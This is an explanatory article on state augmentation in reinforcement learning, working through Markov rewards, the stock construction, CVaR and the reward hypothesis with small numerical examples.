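# State augmentation as a way to recover objectives that Markov rewards miss

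## Markov rewards, larger states and three ways to recover an objective

State augmentation is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A designer adds a summary of the past to the agent's information, so that its choices and rewards can depend on what happened earlier. This is useful because the usual way of specifying a goal, as a number the agent receives at every step, does not capture some goals that people have. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) gives the example of a city's stormwater network. Its operators may want to limit how much polluted water it discharges in the worst 1% of cases, and a policy that keeps the average monthly discharge low may not do that.

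### The decision process

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward, a discount factor and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state for every pair of current state and action. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier states and actions don't change these probabilities.

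A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy assigns each state a set of probabilities over actions. The introductory text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends randomising because an agent that always picks the same action may never discover a better one, and because an opponent in a game can exploit predictable play.

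A Markov reward is a number that the agent receives at each step and that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The number may be random, like the payout of a slot machine, so long as its odds depend on nothing but those three things. The return adds the rewards up. With r₁ for the first reward, r₂ for the next and so on, it is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A value below 1 makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum of rewards finite in an endless run. With γ = 1 the return is the plain total, which suits tasks that end. The goal in ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over all possible random outcomes.

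A history is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and a policy may depend on all of it. In a discounted MDP with a Markov reward and finitely many states and actions, some policy that depends only on the current state does as well as any policy that uses the history. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) starts from this classical result, which can fail for other objectives.

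In a given environment, a policy's trajectory distribution assigns a probability to each complete history. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, call it a trajectory lottery. An objective can score this distribution by the expected return, or by the probability that the return exceeds some threshold. The distribution doesn't depend on what the policy would do in situations that never arise. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, build a two-state environment and a task that accepts one policy but rejects another that differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two policies, even with added memory, because they produce identical histories.

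A more interesting failure in the same work is a grid where the state is the agent's position and the task is "always move in the same direction". Four policies qualify, one per direction, but no Markov reward makes all four strictly better than every other policy, because the reward for a step north from a given square has to be the same whether the previous step went north or east. Memory does help here. If the state also contains the previous direction, the designer can give a reward of 1 for every step that repeats it, and only an agent that never turns collects the maximum.

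### Adding memory to the state

The grid position and the previous direction together form an augmented state, meaning the original state plus a summary of the history that a fixed rule updates at every step. Wang and Chapman describe policies on augmented states as functions of the current state and an extra variable that depends on earlier states and actions.

A designer could always put the whole history into the state, but the number of possible histories grows very quickly. With 10 states and 4 actions, there can be about 10¹⁷ different histories after only ten steps, and the agent will hardly ever meet the same one twice. Abel and colleagues cite this growth as a reason to doubt that rewards on general histories are a reasonable target for learning. A useful summary of the history is small but keeps the information required to express the objective.

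For objectives about the total reward, the usual summary is the stock, a device that Bäuerle and Ott introduced in 2011. It is the running total of reward since the start, plus an initial value that the designer chooses. When the stock is c and the agent receives r, the new stock is

c′ = (c + r)/γ

Without discounting, this rule is ordinary addition. With discounting, dividing by γ scales up past rewards instead of shrinking future ones, so the stock and the return still to come are in the same units and can be added directly. Suppose γ = 0.5, the initial stock is 0, and the agent receives 2 and then 3. The return from the start is 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. After the first reward the stock is 2/0.5 = 4, and adding the coming 3 gives 7, which is 3.5 divided by γ. In general, at every time t, the stock plus the return still to come equals the sum of the initial stock and the full return, divided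 by γᵗ.

The initial value of the stock can change which policy is best. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe an agent that gets a reward of 1 per apple, without discounting, and aims to finish with its stock as close to zero as possible. The best policy collects three apples if the stock starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2. One trained agent can therefore serve several goals when given different initial values.

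Some objectives need no arithmetic at all. Take "deliver only what somebody asked for earlier", with a single kind of parcel. One bit m, equal to 1 while a request is pending, is enough:

- m′ = 1 if a request arrives during this step;
- m′ = 0 if the agent delivers and no request arrives;
- m′ = m otherwise.

The designer gives a reward of 1 for a delivery made when m = 1 and −1 for a delivery made when m = 0. If the original state does not record the request, both deliveries are the same event and must get the same reward. The bit m is the smallest useful case of a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads events and emits rewards according to its current node.

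### A coin and a gamble

One example is a two-step game with no discounting. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal chance. Either way, it arrives in the same state, where it chooses between "safe", which gives a reward of 1, and "gamble", which gives 0 or 3 with equal chance.

One possible objective is to maximise the probability of a total of at least 3. Another is to protect the bad outcomes by maximising the average total over the worst half of them. That average is a case of conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR: the average return over the worst fraction τ of outcomes, here with τ = 0.5. Higher is better. (Wang and Chapman work with costs, so in their survey the tail is the expensive end and lower is better.)

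| Policy | Possible totals | Expected total | Chance of at least 3 | Worst-half average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 or 3, equally likely | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always gamble | 0, 2, 3 or 5, equally likely | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gamble after 0, safe after 2 | 0 (probability 0.25), 3 (0.75) | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Safe after 0, gamble after 2 | 1 (0.5), 2 (0.25), 5 (0.25) | 2.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

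A policy that ignores the first payment chooses only the probability p of gambling. Its total is 1 with probability (1 − p)/2, and 0 or 2 with probability p/4 each. These are the only outcomes below 3. Whatever the value of p, their combined probability is one half and their average is 1, so every such policy scores 0.5 on the threshold objective and 1 on the worst-half average.

If the state also includes the stock, which starts at 0, the policy can depend on whether the coin gave 0 or 2. After a 2, playing safe guarantees a total of 3. After a 0, only gambling can reach 3, and it does so half the time. The chance of at least 3 is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The worst half of the outcomes is split equally between totals of 0 and 3, so its average is 1.5.

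This policy has a lower expected total than always gambling, so an agent that maximises the expected payoff would never choose it. No other Markov reward on the original state would lead to it either. In the second state the reward cannot depend on what the coin paid, so the gain from gambling over playing safe is the same after a 0 and after a 2. To make the third policy in the table optimal, a reward must make the two actions equally good, and then every policy is optimal.

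### Three senses of recovery

To recover an objective is to enlarge the state so that ordinary reinforcement learning pursues that objective. Authors use the term in different senses, which causes much of the disagreement over state augmentation.

The most demanding sense is recovering the ranking, which requires one reward on the augmented state that orders all policies exactly as the objective does. The threshold objective can be recovered in this sense. The reward is 0 after the coin, and at the end it is 1 if the stock plus the last payment is at least 3 and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected reward is then its probability of finishing with at least 3, so the reward and the objective rank all policies the same way.

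Recovering an optimum requires only that every policy that is optimal for one reward on the augmented state is also optimal for the objective. The reward may rank the remaining policies in any order. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose reward has the right optimum but the wrong ranking. Cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen is really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the robot's reward is 1 for each room. Both measures are highest when the robot cleans all three. Yet the reward ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) above cleaning the kitchen alone (1), although the true values are 2.5 and 3. Subramani and colleagues compare formalisms by the rankings they can express because training often stops short of the best policy, and a reward with the right ranking is then more likely to give a useful signal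 than one with only the right optimum.

Abel and colleagues similarly prove that there are tasks no Markov reward captures, whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of histories of a fixed length.

Some objectives yield only to parameter search, in which the designer solves a family of augmented problems, one for each value of a parameter, and then searches over that parameter. CVaR is the standard case. Ávila Pires and colleagues adapt a theorem of Bäuerle and Ott according to which the best achievable CVaR is the largest value, over all policies and all numbers b, of

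b + (1/τ) · E[min(G − b, 0)]

Here E denotes the average over outcomes, and the initial stock is −b. For a fixed b, the only average in the formula is an expected utility, the average of a fixed function of the return, which is much easier to handle than a tail average. In the coin game with τ = 0.5, setting b = 1 favours playing safe after a 0 and gives a score of at most 1. At b = 2 every policy scores exactly 1. At b = 3 the best policy gambles after a 0 and plays safe after a 2, and it scores 1.5, the highest score for any b.

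With b = 3, a single reward has the right optimum, but no reward on this augmented state ranks all the policies correctly. Let x be the expected reward that an agent gains by gambling instead of playing safe after a 0, and y the corresponding gain after a 2. Three policies in the table have a worst-half average of 1, so a reward that ranked policies correctly would give them equal expected reward. Always safe ties with always gamble, so x + y = 0. Always safe also ties with "safe after 0, gamble after 2", so y = 0. Then x = 0 too, and the policy with a worst-half average of 1.5 gets the same expected reward as the other three.

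### Rewards that already contain the answer

All this would be trivial if the designer could choose any reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any policy there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal, and that for a deterministic policy there is one that makes it the only optimum. In the deterministic case, the reward gives 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. They credit Leike and colleagues (2018) with an earlier version of the result that used rewards on histories.

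In the coin game, that means giving a reward of 1 for gambling after a 0 and 1 for playing safe after a 2. The only policy that earns the full reward is the best one for both objectives. But the designer has to solve the problem before writing this reward, so learning from it only reproduces the solution and doesn't recover any missing objective.

The difference shows when the safe payment rises from 1 to 3, so that playing safe always reaches a total of at least 3. The copied reward is still given for gambling after a 0, and the agent that maximises it succeeds with probability 0.75. The reward "1 at the end if the total is at least 3" needs no revision and leads to the policy that always succeeds. So the rule has to be that the designer writes the reward from the objective, without first finding the best policy. Parameter search satisfies this rule, because the formula for CVaR follows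 from τ alone and the search finds b = 3. Setting b = 3 at the outset, based on the table, would break it.

The rule does not count against the reward-design algorithms that Abel and colleagues propose. Given a set of acceptable policies, these algorithms compute in polynomial time a reward that singles out that set, or report that none exists. The set is the task itself, so the designer has it from the start. Somebody who wants a high CVaR has no such set and is trying to find out which policies belong in it.

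There are three views of how far state augmentation can go. The first is that any sensible objective becomes an ordinary reward once the state contains enough of the past. The second is that some objectives cannot be written as a Markov reward on any state space. Subramani and colleagues formalise one example: a particular course of events should happen with probability at least 0.5, with no credit for any probability above that. The third is that translating the objective into a reward is unnecessary, and that the agent should optimise the objective directly on the distribution of returns, as the methods of Ávila Pires and colleagues do.

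## The view that a goal only needs a larger state

The case for the first view starts with the economist David Kreps. In *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, I* (1977), he replaced the sum of rewards with an arbitrary utility function on the sequence of states, meaning any rule that gives each possible sequence a number. The decision-maker maximises the average of that number. For example, someone who receives offers for a house one at a time, and can return to any earlier one, cares about the highest offer rather than the sum of the offers.

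With an arbitrary utility function, the best action can depend on everything that has happened so far. In the working paper *Markov Decision Problems II*, Kreps encoded the past in a summary. If the problem is well behaved, some optimal strategy chooses every action from the current state and the summary alone. The house seller's summary is the highest offer so far, so offers of 3, 7 and 5 leave her in the same position as offers of 7, 3 and 5. In *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, II* (1977), Kreps investigated when a strategy can ignore the past. He also found by example that his definition of a stationary problem did not suit generalisations of the average reward per step.

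### Tasks and their rewards

Kreps took the utility function as given. Abel and colleagues start one step earlier, with a thought experiment in which a designer, Alice, must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward. Alice may think of the task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of histories of a fixed length. An ordering of histories can express that Bob should reach a goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reach a subgoal in under twenty. An ordering of policies can also rank bad outcomes. In a grid with a goal and a fire, for example, it can place standing still above walking into the fire, a preference that "reach the goal as quickly as possible" leaves out.

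Abel and colleagues use two standards for whether a reward captures a set of acceptable policies. Under the strict one, all acceptable policies must be optimal and all others worse. Under the looser one, acceptable policies may differ in expected return, as long as each of them beats every unacceptable policy. In one example, the agent visits two states, left and right, whatever it does, and chooses between actions a₁ and a₂ in each. Alice accepts every policy except "a₂ in both states". A reward that is lower for a₂ than for a₁ meets the looser standard. No Markov reward meets the strict one, because a₂ would have to be optimal in each state, and choosing it in both would then be optimal too.

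For a similar reason, no Markov reward makes only the acceptable policies optimal for the task "act differently in the two states". Two policies are acceptable: a₁ on the left with a₂ on the right, and the reverse. A reward that makes both of them optimal makes both actions optimal in both states, so "always a₁" and "always a₂" are optimal too. The looser standard, which requires each acceptable policy to have a higher return than each unacceptable one, also cannot be met if the agent's actions don't affect where it goes. Each policy's return is then a left part plus a right part, so the two acceptable policies have the same combined return as the two unacceptable ones. This is an "entailment" counterexample, because the values of some policies fix the values of others. The task from the previous section that accepts one policy and rejects another with identical histories is a "steady state"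 counterexample.

Sets of acceptable policies often have no matching Markov reward, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets for each of many settings, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They warn that these trends probably depend on the environments they chose.

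Abel, Dabney and colleagues' algorithm finds a reward using the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights are its expected discounted visits to each state. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from them by a single action, and uses a linear program to find suitable rewards or establish that none exist. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests treating the absence of suitable rewards as a sign that the state representation may be insufficient. That is a good test for entailment failures. In the steady-state case there are also no suitable rewards, but a larger state would not change that.

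### Goals as preferences over histories

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) give the first view its most complete form in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. The hypothesis, proposed by Richard Sutton, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling and colleagues work out which conditions a goal must satisfy for this to be true.

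They model a goal as a person's preferences over probability distributions on finite histories. For example, she might compare one certain history with an even chance of two others. These preferences are defined without reference to an environment. An environment and a policy together determine a trajectory distribution, and she prefers one policy to another if, from some history length onwards, she always prefers the distribution it produces.

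Because the goal is defined before the environment, a reward that expresses it works in every environment. Abel and colleagues start from policies within a given environment, so their approach doesn't guarantee this. They prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits all of them.

Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A ≽ B means that the person likes A at least as much as B, and A ~ B means that she is indifferent between them. The mixture pA + (1 − p)C is a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

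- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Bowling and colleagues explain independence with food. Somebody who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip for an apple or chocolate over an equally weighted flip for a banana or chocolate. The chocolate is the same in both cases, so it should not affect the choice.

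Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes, here histories, such that the person always prefers the distribution with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. Given u, a reward is easy to write down. If h is the history so far and t the next transition (an observation and an action), the reward is the change in utility:

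r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h followed by t. The rewards along a history add up to its utility, because the intermediate terms cancel and u can be 0 for the empty history. So any goal that satisfies the four axioms can be expressed as an ordinary reward once the state contains the full history. Bowling and colleagues call this result trivial, but the first view is based on it.

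In the coin game, a utility that is 1 when the total is at least 3 and 0 otherwise gives the reward from the previous section. That reward depends on the history only through the running total, so the stock, a summary in Kreps's sense, can replace the history.

### When the latest transition is enough

A Markov reward can't refer to h, and for this Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A be the distribution that puts the transition t in front of every history in A. Under the axiom, every transition t has a discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

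u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

An earlier event may shrink the difference between two futures, but it must shrink all differences by the same factor, and it may never reverse one. Preferences contain no numbers, so Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as an indifference between two lotteries. With w = 1/(1 + γ(t)), it reads

w(t·A) + (1 − w)B ~ w(t·B) + (1 − w)A

If γ(t) = 1, then w is one half. Suppose t is a tedious delay and a fair coin will decide between a wonderful future and a dull one. The person must be indifferent to which of the two futures the delay precedes, since she will have to sit through it with the same probability either way.

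The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t), both depending only on the transition, such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

To prove the equivalence, let A be a single history h and B the empty history, whose utility is 0. The axiom becomes u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t)u(h), and setting r(t) = u(t) gives the formula. Conversely, if the formula holds, then u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) = r(t) for every h. Equating the left side for two different histories and rearranging gives back the axiom.

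Applying the formula repeatedly gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on. A constant γ below 1 is ordinary discounting, γ = 1 is the plain total, and γ(t) = 0 ends an episode. The theorem also covers less familiar goals. For example, the utility of a non-negative total G might be 1 − 2^(−G), so that each further unit is worth half as much as the one before. A certain total of 2 then has utility 0.75, while an even chance of 0 or 4 has only about 0.47. An agent with this utility is risk-averse but needs no memory, because a payment of x can be given r(t) = 1 − 2^(−x) and γ(t) = 2^(−x). Two payments of 1 then give 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is the utility of a total of 2.

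*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) adds a different condition to the four axioms, that A ≽ B exactly when t·A ≽ t·B, so no past event changes how the person ranks possible futures. Bowling and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to their own axiom if discount factors may exceed 1 (their proof assumes factors above 0). For a goal that satisfies the first four axioms, a designer therefore needs extra memory when some earlier event would change her ranking of what comes next. In the coin game, a payment of 2 changes the ranking. Payments of 1 and 0 are equally good on their own, since both fall short of 3, but after a payment of 2, the 1 is strictly better because it brings the total to 3.

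Bowling and colleagues also describe an algorithm that turns preferences into a reward. For every transition t, it considers the outcomes "t once" and "t twice in a row". It sorts all these outcomes, then places each on a utility scale by searching for the mixture of the best and worst outcomes that is equally good. The reward r(t) is the utility of "t once". Since u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), the discount γ(t) is u(t·t)/r(t) − 1 whenever r(t) is not 0. With 10 observations and 4 actions, the algorithm needs about 80 outcomes, compared with 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, possible ten-step histories.

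The saving holds only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms, which the algorithm cannot check. If a designer's ranking of actions depended on what came before, the algorithm would still return a reward and a discount, with no warning that they express a different goal. The linear program of Abel and colleagues would report a failure.

### The two counterexamples again

Bowling and colleagues trace the entailment failure to their fifth axiom. Suppose the agent acts first in the left state and then in the right one. Let A be the history "a₂ on the right" and B the history "a₁ on the right". Alice wants the actions to differ, so after a₁ on the left she strictly prefers A, and the axiom requires u(A) > u(B). After a₂ on the left she strictly prefers B, and the axiom requires u(B) > u(A), which is a contradiction. Bowling and colleagues mention only the case where the agent begins with a₁,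 which on its own is compatible with the axiom.

Adding the first action to the state solves the problem. The right state then has two versions, "after a₁" and "after a₂", so A and B are no longer the same two futures in both cases, and a reward of 1 for a different action in each version expresses the task. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) develops a procedure of this kind, which Bowling and colleagues describe as a simple state construction that resolves the counterexample. The procedure uses a reward bundle, a finite-state machine that defines a reward which would otherwise depend on the history. Bowling and colleagues expect that a variant of their fifth axiom would cover every goal that a reward bundle can express, but they only sketch this extension.

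The designer can hold the extra memory instead of the agent. In a variant that Bowling and colleagues call objective goals, the preferences are about what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes, and the designer sends the agent rewards that are already discounted. The reward is then well defined, but the agent may not be able to act on it. If the designer of the coin game tracks the total and the agent sees only the current state, the agent can't play safe after a 2 and gamble after a 0. Bowling and colleagues avoid this problem by letting policies depend on the whole history. If an agent's policy depends only on its current state, that state must include the memory.

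The steady-state counterexample gets a different answer, which is that Alice's task is not a goal in the sense used by Bowling and colleagues. They assume that preferences over policies follow from preferences over trajectory distributions, and the policy Alice accepts has the same trajectory distribution as the one she rejects. They defend the assumption by arguing that when a goal consists of prescribed behaviour, an intelligent agent has nothing to work out and need only carry out the policy that defines the goal.

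This answer rules out the counterexample by definition, but some people do care what a system would do in situations that never arise. The owner of a guard robot may object to one that would attack a child, even if no child ever comes near it. Her objection usually rests on the possibility that a child might come. If the environment gives that event any positive probability, a robot that would attack and one that wouldn't produce different distributions, and a preference between them is a legitimate goal. The definition therefore excludes only preferences about what a system would do in impossible situations.

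### How much of the history to keep

A state that contains the full history is sufficient in theory but nearly useless for learning, because such states hardly ever recur. Bowling and colleagues concede that an agent or observer with bounded resources may not even be able to compute the history reward, since this generally requires remembering the full history.

The formula for the history reward also shows when two histories can share a state. If every continuation changes the utility by the same amount after h as after h′, then all future rewards agree and the designer can merge the two histories without changing the goal. This is why a single bit is enough for the parcel task. In the threshold task, all totals of 3 or more can merge if payments are never negative, because nothing that happens later can change the utility. The totals 0 and 2 must stay separate. Some goals need infinitely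 many groups of histories.

What an agent has to remember depends on its observations as well as its goal. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for settings where both rewards and observations may depend on the past. If, given the current action, the agent's compact state contains everything in the history that is relevant to the current reward and to predicting the next observation, then policies that use only the compact state can do as well as policies that use the full history. The proof takes the reward as given, so a designer can use the condition to check that a compact state is large enough for a reward she already has, but not to determine whether her goal can be expressed as a reward.

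### What the four axioms exclude

Whether a goal can be expressed as a reward on some state, however large, depends on the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and people can reasonably doubt several of them. Completeness fails for someone who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare, an example Bowling and colleagues mention. Continuity fails for a passenger who prefers a fast trip to a slow one but would not accept any risk of a fatal crash to save time, so no mixture of the fast trip and the crash is exactly as good to her as the slow trip.

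Psychologists have also found that people's choices violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour people show in pursuing it, so muddled behaviour does not prove that the goal is muddled. This reply is fair for the theorem but less convincing for the algorithm, which asks a person to compare lotteries, because psychologists found many of the violations in such comparisons.

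Independence is the most important of the four axioms for state augmentation, because the theorem does not apply to a goal that violates it. Bowling and colleagues support it with sequential consistency, a weaker principle that follows from it. This principle holds that the way a person ranks continuations of a history should not change when that history goes from a possibility to a fact. They compare a violation to the familiar inconsistency of preferring $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but taking the $100 when the hundredth day comes. A planner with such preferences makes plans that she will later want to abandon.

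The worst-half average in the coin game conflicts with this principle. After a 2, playing safe is strictly better than gambling if the policy would have gambled after a 0, but the two actions are equally good if it would have played safe after a 0. The value of an action after a 2 thus depends on what the agent would have done after a 0. This cannot happen with an expected utility, even if the state contains the whole history.

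## The view that some objectives fail on every state space

According to the second view, no amount of memory can turn the worst-half average, or many other objectives, into a reward. For tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, an exact boundary separates the objectives a reward can rank correctly from those it can't.

### The boundary

Suppose every run lasts T steps and there are finitely many states and actions. A state is history-based if a fixed rule computes it from the history, as with the stock, the parcel bit or the full history. A reward on some history-based state recovers an objective's ranking of policies if and only if the objective ranks them by the expected value of some utility function u of the whole history.

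One direction uses the history reward of Bowling and colleagues, which equals the change in utility at each step, so the rewards add up to u. Giving zero reward until the last step and then u(h) works equally well. If the agent discounts by γ, the designer divides this last reward by γᵀ⁻¹ to cancel the discount.

For the other direction, take any reward on any history-based state. A complete history determines every state the agent passed through, so it also determines the sum of the rewards (or the average of that sum, if the rewards are random). Call this number U(h), and let P(h) be the probability that a policy produces the history h. The policy's expected return is

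Σ P(h) · U(h)

where the sum runs over all complete histories. This is an expected utility, with U as the utility function. A larger state gives the designer more functions U to choose from, but the expected return stays linear in the trajectory distribution.

Subramani and colleagues point out that, by the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, a complete and transitive ranking of trajectory distributions violates continuity or independence if it can't be represented as the expected value of some function of trajectories.

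### A test with a coin flip

Linearity gives a way to show that no reward recovers an objective. Suppose a fair coin flip before the first step decides whether to follow policy A or policy B. Each history's probability under this mixture is the average of its probabilities under A and B, so the mixture's expected return is the average of theirs. This holds for every reward on every history-based state. If an objective rates A and B equally but their mixture better or worse, no such reward recovers its ranking. If it rates A above B, a reward can recover the ranking only if the objective rates the mixture strictly between them.

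An agent that remembers its full history can imitate the mixture without including the coin in its state. It weights A and B by how probable each made the actions taken so far, then draws its next action from the weighted mixture. For example, if A always goes left and B always goes right, the agent picks a direction at random and then sticks to it.

Flipping a coin once to choose between two policies differs from averaging their action probabilities in every state. If one policy always goes left and the other always goes right, the coin flip produces "left, left" or "right, right" over two steps, each with probability one half, whereas averaging produces all four sequences with probability one quarter each. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) contains a six-state example in which averaging two policies' action probabilities gives a policy with lower entropy over visited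 states, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its visits, than the average entropy of the two original policies. A coin flip between the same two policies can't have this effect, because it averages their state distributions and entropy is a concave function of the state distribution.

CVaR fails the test. Suppose that an agent chooses at the start between a sure total of 1.5 and a gamble that gives 0 with probability 1/4 and 3 with probability 3/4, the same odds as the best policy in the coin game. Both options have a worst-half average of 1.5. Their even mixture gives 0 with probability 1/8, 1.5 with probability 1/2 and 3 with probability 3/8. Its worst half consists of all the zeros and some of the 1.5s, with an average of

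(1/8 · 0 + 3/8 · 1.5) / (1/2) = 1.125

The loss comes from the choice of b in the CVaR formula. For a fixed b, the score b + 2 · E[min(G − b, 0)] is linear in the distribution of G. The sure total scores 1.5 at b = 1.5, but the gamble scores 1.5 only at b = 3. The mixture must use one b for both. Its best score is 1.125, at b = 1.5, where the sure total scores 1.5 and the gamble scores 0.75.

Because CVaR is the maximum of linear scores, a mixture never has a higher CVaR than the better of its two parts. An agent with enough memory therefore never needs to randomise to reach the best CVaR, so a search over b can find an optimal policy even though no single reward reproduces the ranking.

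An objective that penalises variance behaves similarly. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1. If the penalty for variance is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of what the agent first received. They attribute the failure of Markov rewards in this example to a violation of their fifth axiom and conclude that a larger state overcomes it. A larger state does recover the optimum but not the ranking, because a variance penalty also violates independence. Under the objective "mean minus variance", a sure total of 0 scores 0, and so does an even chance of 0 or 2, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. An even mixture of these two options has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75, so it scores −0.25.

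### Objectives that need randomness

With the entropy of visited states, the mixture comes out better than its parts instead of worse. Researchers use this objective for exploration, where an agent that doesn't yet have a reward should see as much of its environment as possible. Suppose that the agent makes a single choice between two end states and goes left with probability p. The entropy of the end states is

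−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is 0 for the policies "always left" and "always right", and it reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, only at p = 1/2.

No reward recovers even the optimum here. If the agent gets a for ending on the left and b for ending on the right, its expected reward is pa + (1 − p)b. At least one of the two deterministic policies is always optimal, and both have an entropy of 0. Searching over a parameterised family of rewards fails too, because every reward in the family has this problem. In general, every reward on a history-based state has a deterministic optimal policy in a task of fixed length, so no such reward can make random behaviour the only optimum. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability", which is not the only optimal policy for any Markov reward.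 Some algorithms maximise entropy directly, but they don't do so by optimising one fixed reward.

One loophole is to add a random bit to the state. The designer gives a reward of 1 if the agent goes left when the bit is 0 or right when it is 1. The optimal policy now follows the bit, so it is deterministic and ends in each state half the time. Any irrelevant random feature of the original state could serve as the bit. Taken literally, this recovers an optimum, because every policy that maximises the reward has the highest possible entropy.

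But the designer chose a fair bit and a matching rule because she already knew that an even split was best. Suppose that choosing "right" takes the agent to the right only 60% of the time and to the left otherwise. The matching reward still makes the agent choose "right" half the time, so it ends on the right in only 30% of runs, and the entropy falls to 0.61. The best policy chooses "right" with probability 5/6, which makes the end states equally likely. To repair the reward, the designer has to find this policy first and then set the bit's odds to match it.

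The matching reward also ranks policies incorrectly. A policy that ignores the bit and flips its own coin has an entropy of ln 2, while the policy "always left" has an entropy of 0. Both earn the same expected reward because each matches the bit half the time.

### One run or many

The entropy of the two end states measures how visits spread over many runs, since the agent visits only one of them in each run. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this kind of objective from a similar one that scores each run separately. Let d be the share of time a run spends in each state, and let F be a function of d, such as its entropy. The many-run objective, F(E[d]), averages d over all runs before applying F. The single-run objective, E[F(d)], applies F to each run's d and then averages the results.

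In ordinary reinforcement learning, F multiplies the time spent in each state by that state's reward and adds up the products. This F is linear, so the objectives F(E[d]) and E[F(d)] agree. If F is curved, they can have different best policies, and only E[F(d)] is sure to be an expected utility of the history. Adding memory to the state fully recovers the ranking of policies by E[F(d)]. In the construction of Mutti and colleagues, the state is the full history, and the reward is F(d) at the last step and 0 before that.

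Suppose the agent in the entropy example chooses between left and right twice in each run. Choosing at random both times gives a many-run entropy of ln 2, the maximum. But half of these runs visit the same state twice and have an entropy of 0, so the single-run score is about 0.35. If the agent instead remembers its first choice and then makes the other one, it scores ln 2 in every run.

Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, prove that deterministic policies with memory are always sufficient to maximise the single-run entropy, while policies without memory generally are not. Stochastic policies without memory are sufficient for the many-run entropy. They also prove that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The single-run objective can therefore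 be written as a reward in principle but can still be very hard to optimise.

Mutti and colleagues compared the single-run and many-run objectives in three small environments. In an exploration task with three states and runs of six steps, the best policy for the single-run objective visited all states equally often in every run. The best policy for the many-run objective randomised in all three states and visited them unevenly in some runs. In an imitation task with runs of twelve steps, the single-run policy matched the expert's state frequencies of 1/3 and 2/3 exactly, while the many-run policy sometimes missed them. They made these environments as simple as possible, so the results show that the gap exists but give little indication of how large it is in realistic tasks.

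Their third example uses CVaR, but it does not show that memory makes CVaR linear. In their objective, F takes the state frequencies of one run, which determine a single return. The CVaR used to protect a city against its worst months compares different runs, so it has no single-run version.

Mutti and colleagues argue that the single-run objective is often the one that matters, as when a trader deploys a strategy once and cares about the result of that run. They also prove a bound on the loss from optimising the many-run objective when there will be only n runs. For a sufficiently smooth F, the loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so 100 times as many runs make the bound ten times smaller.

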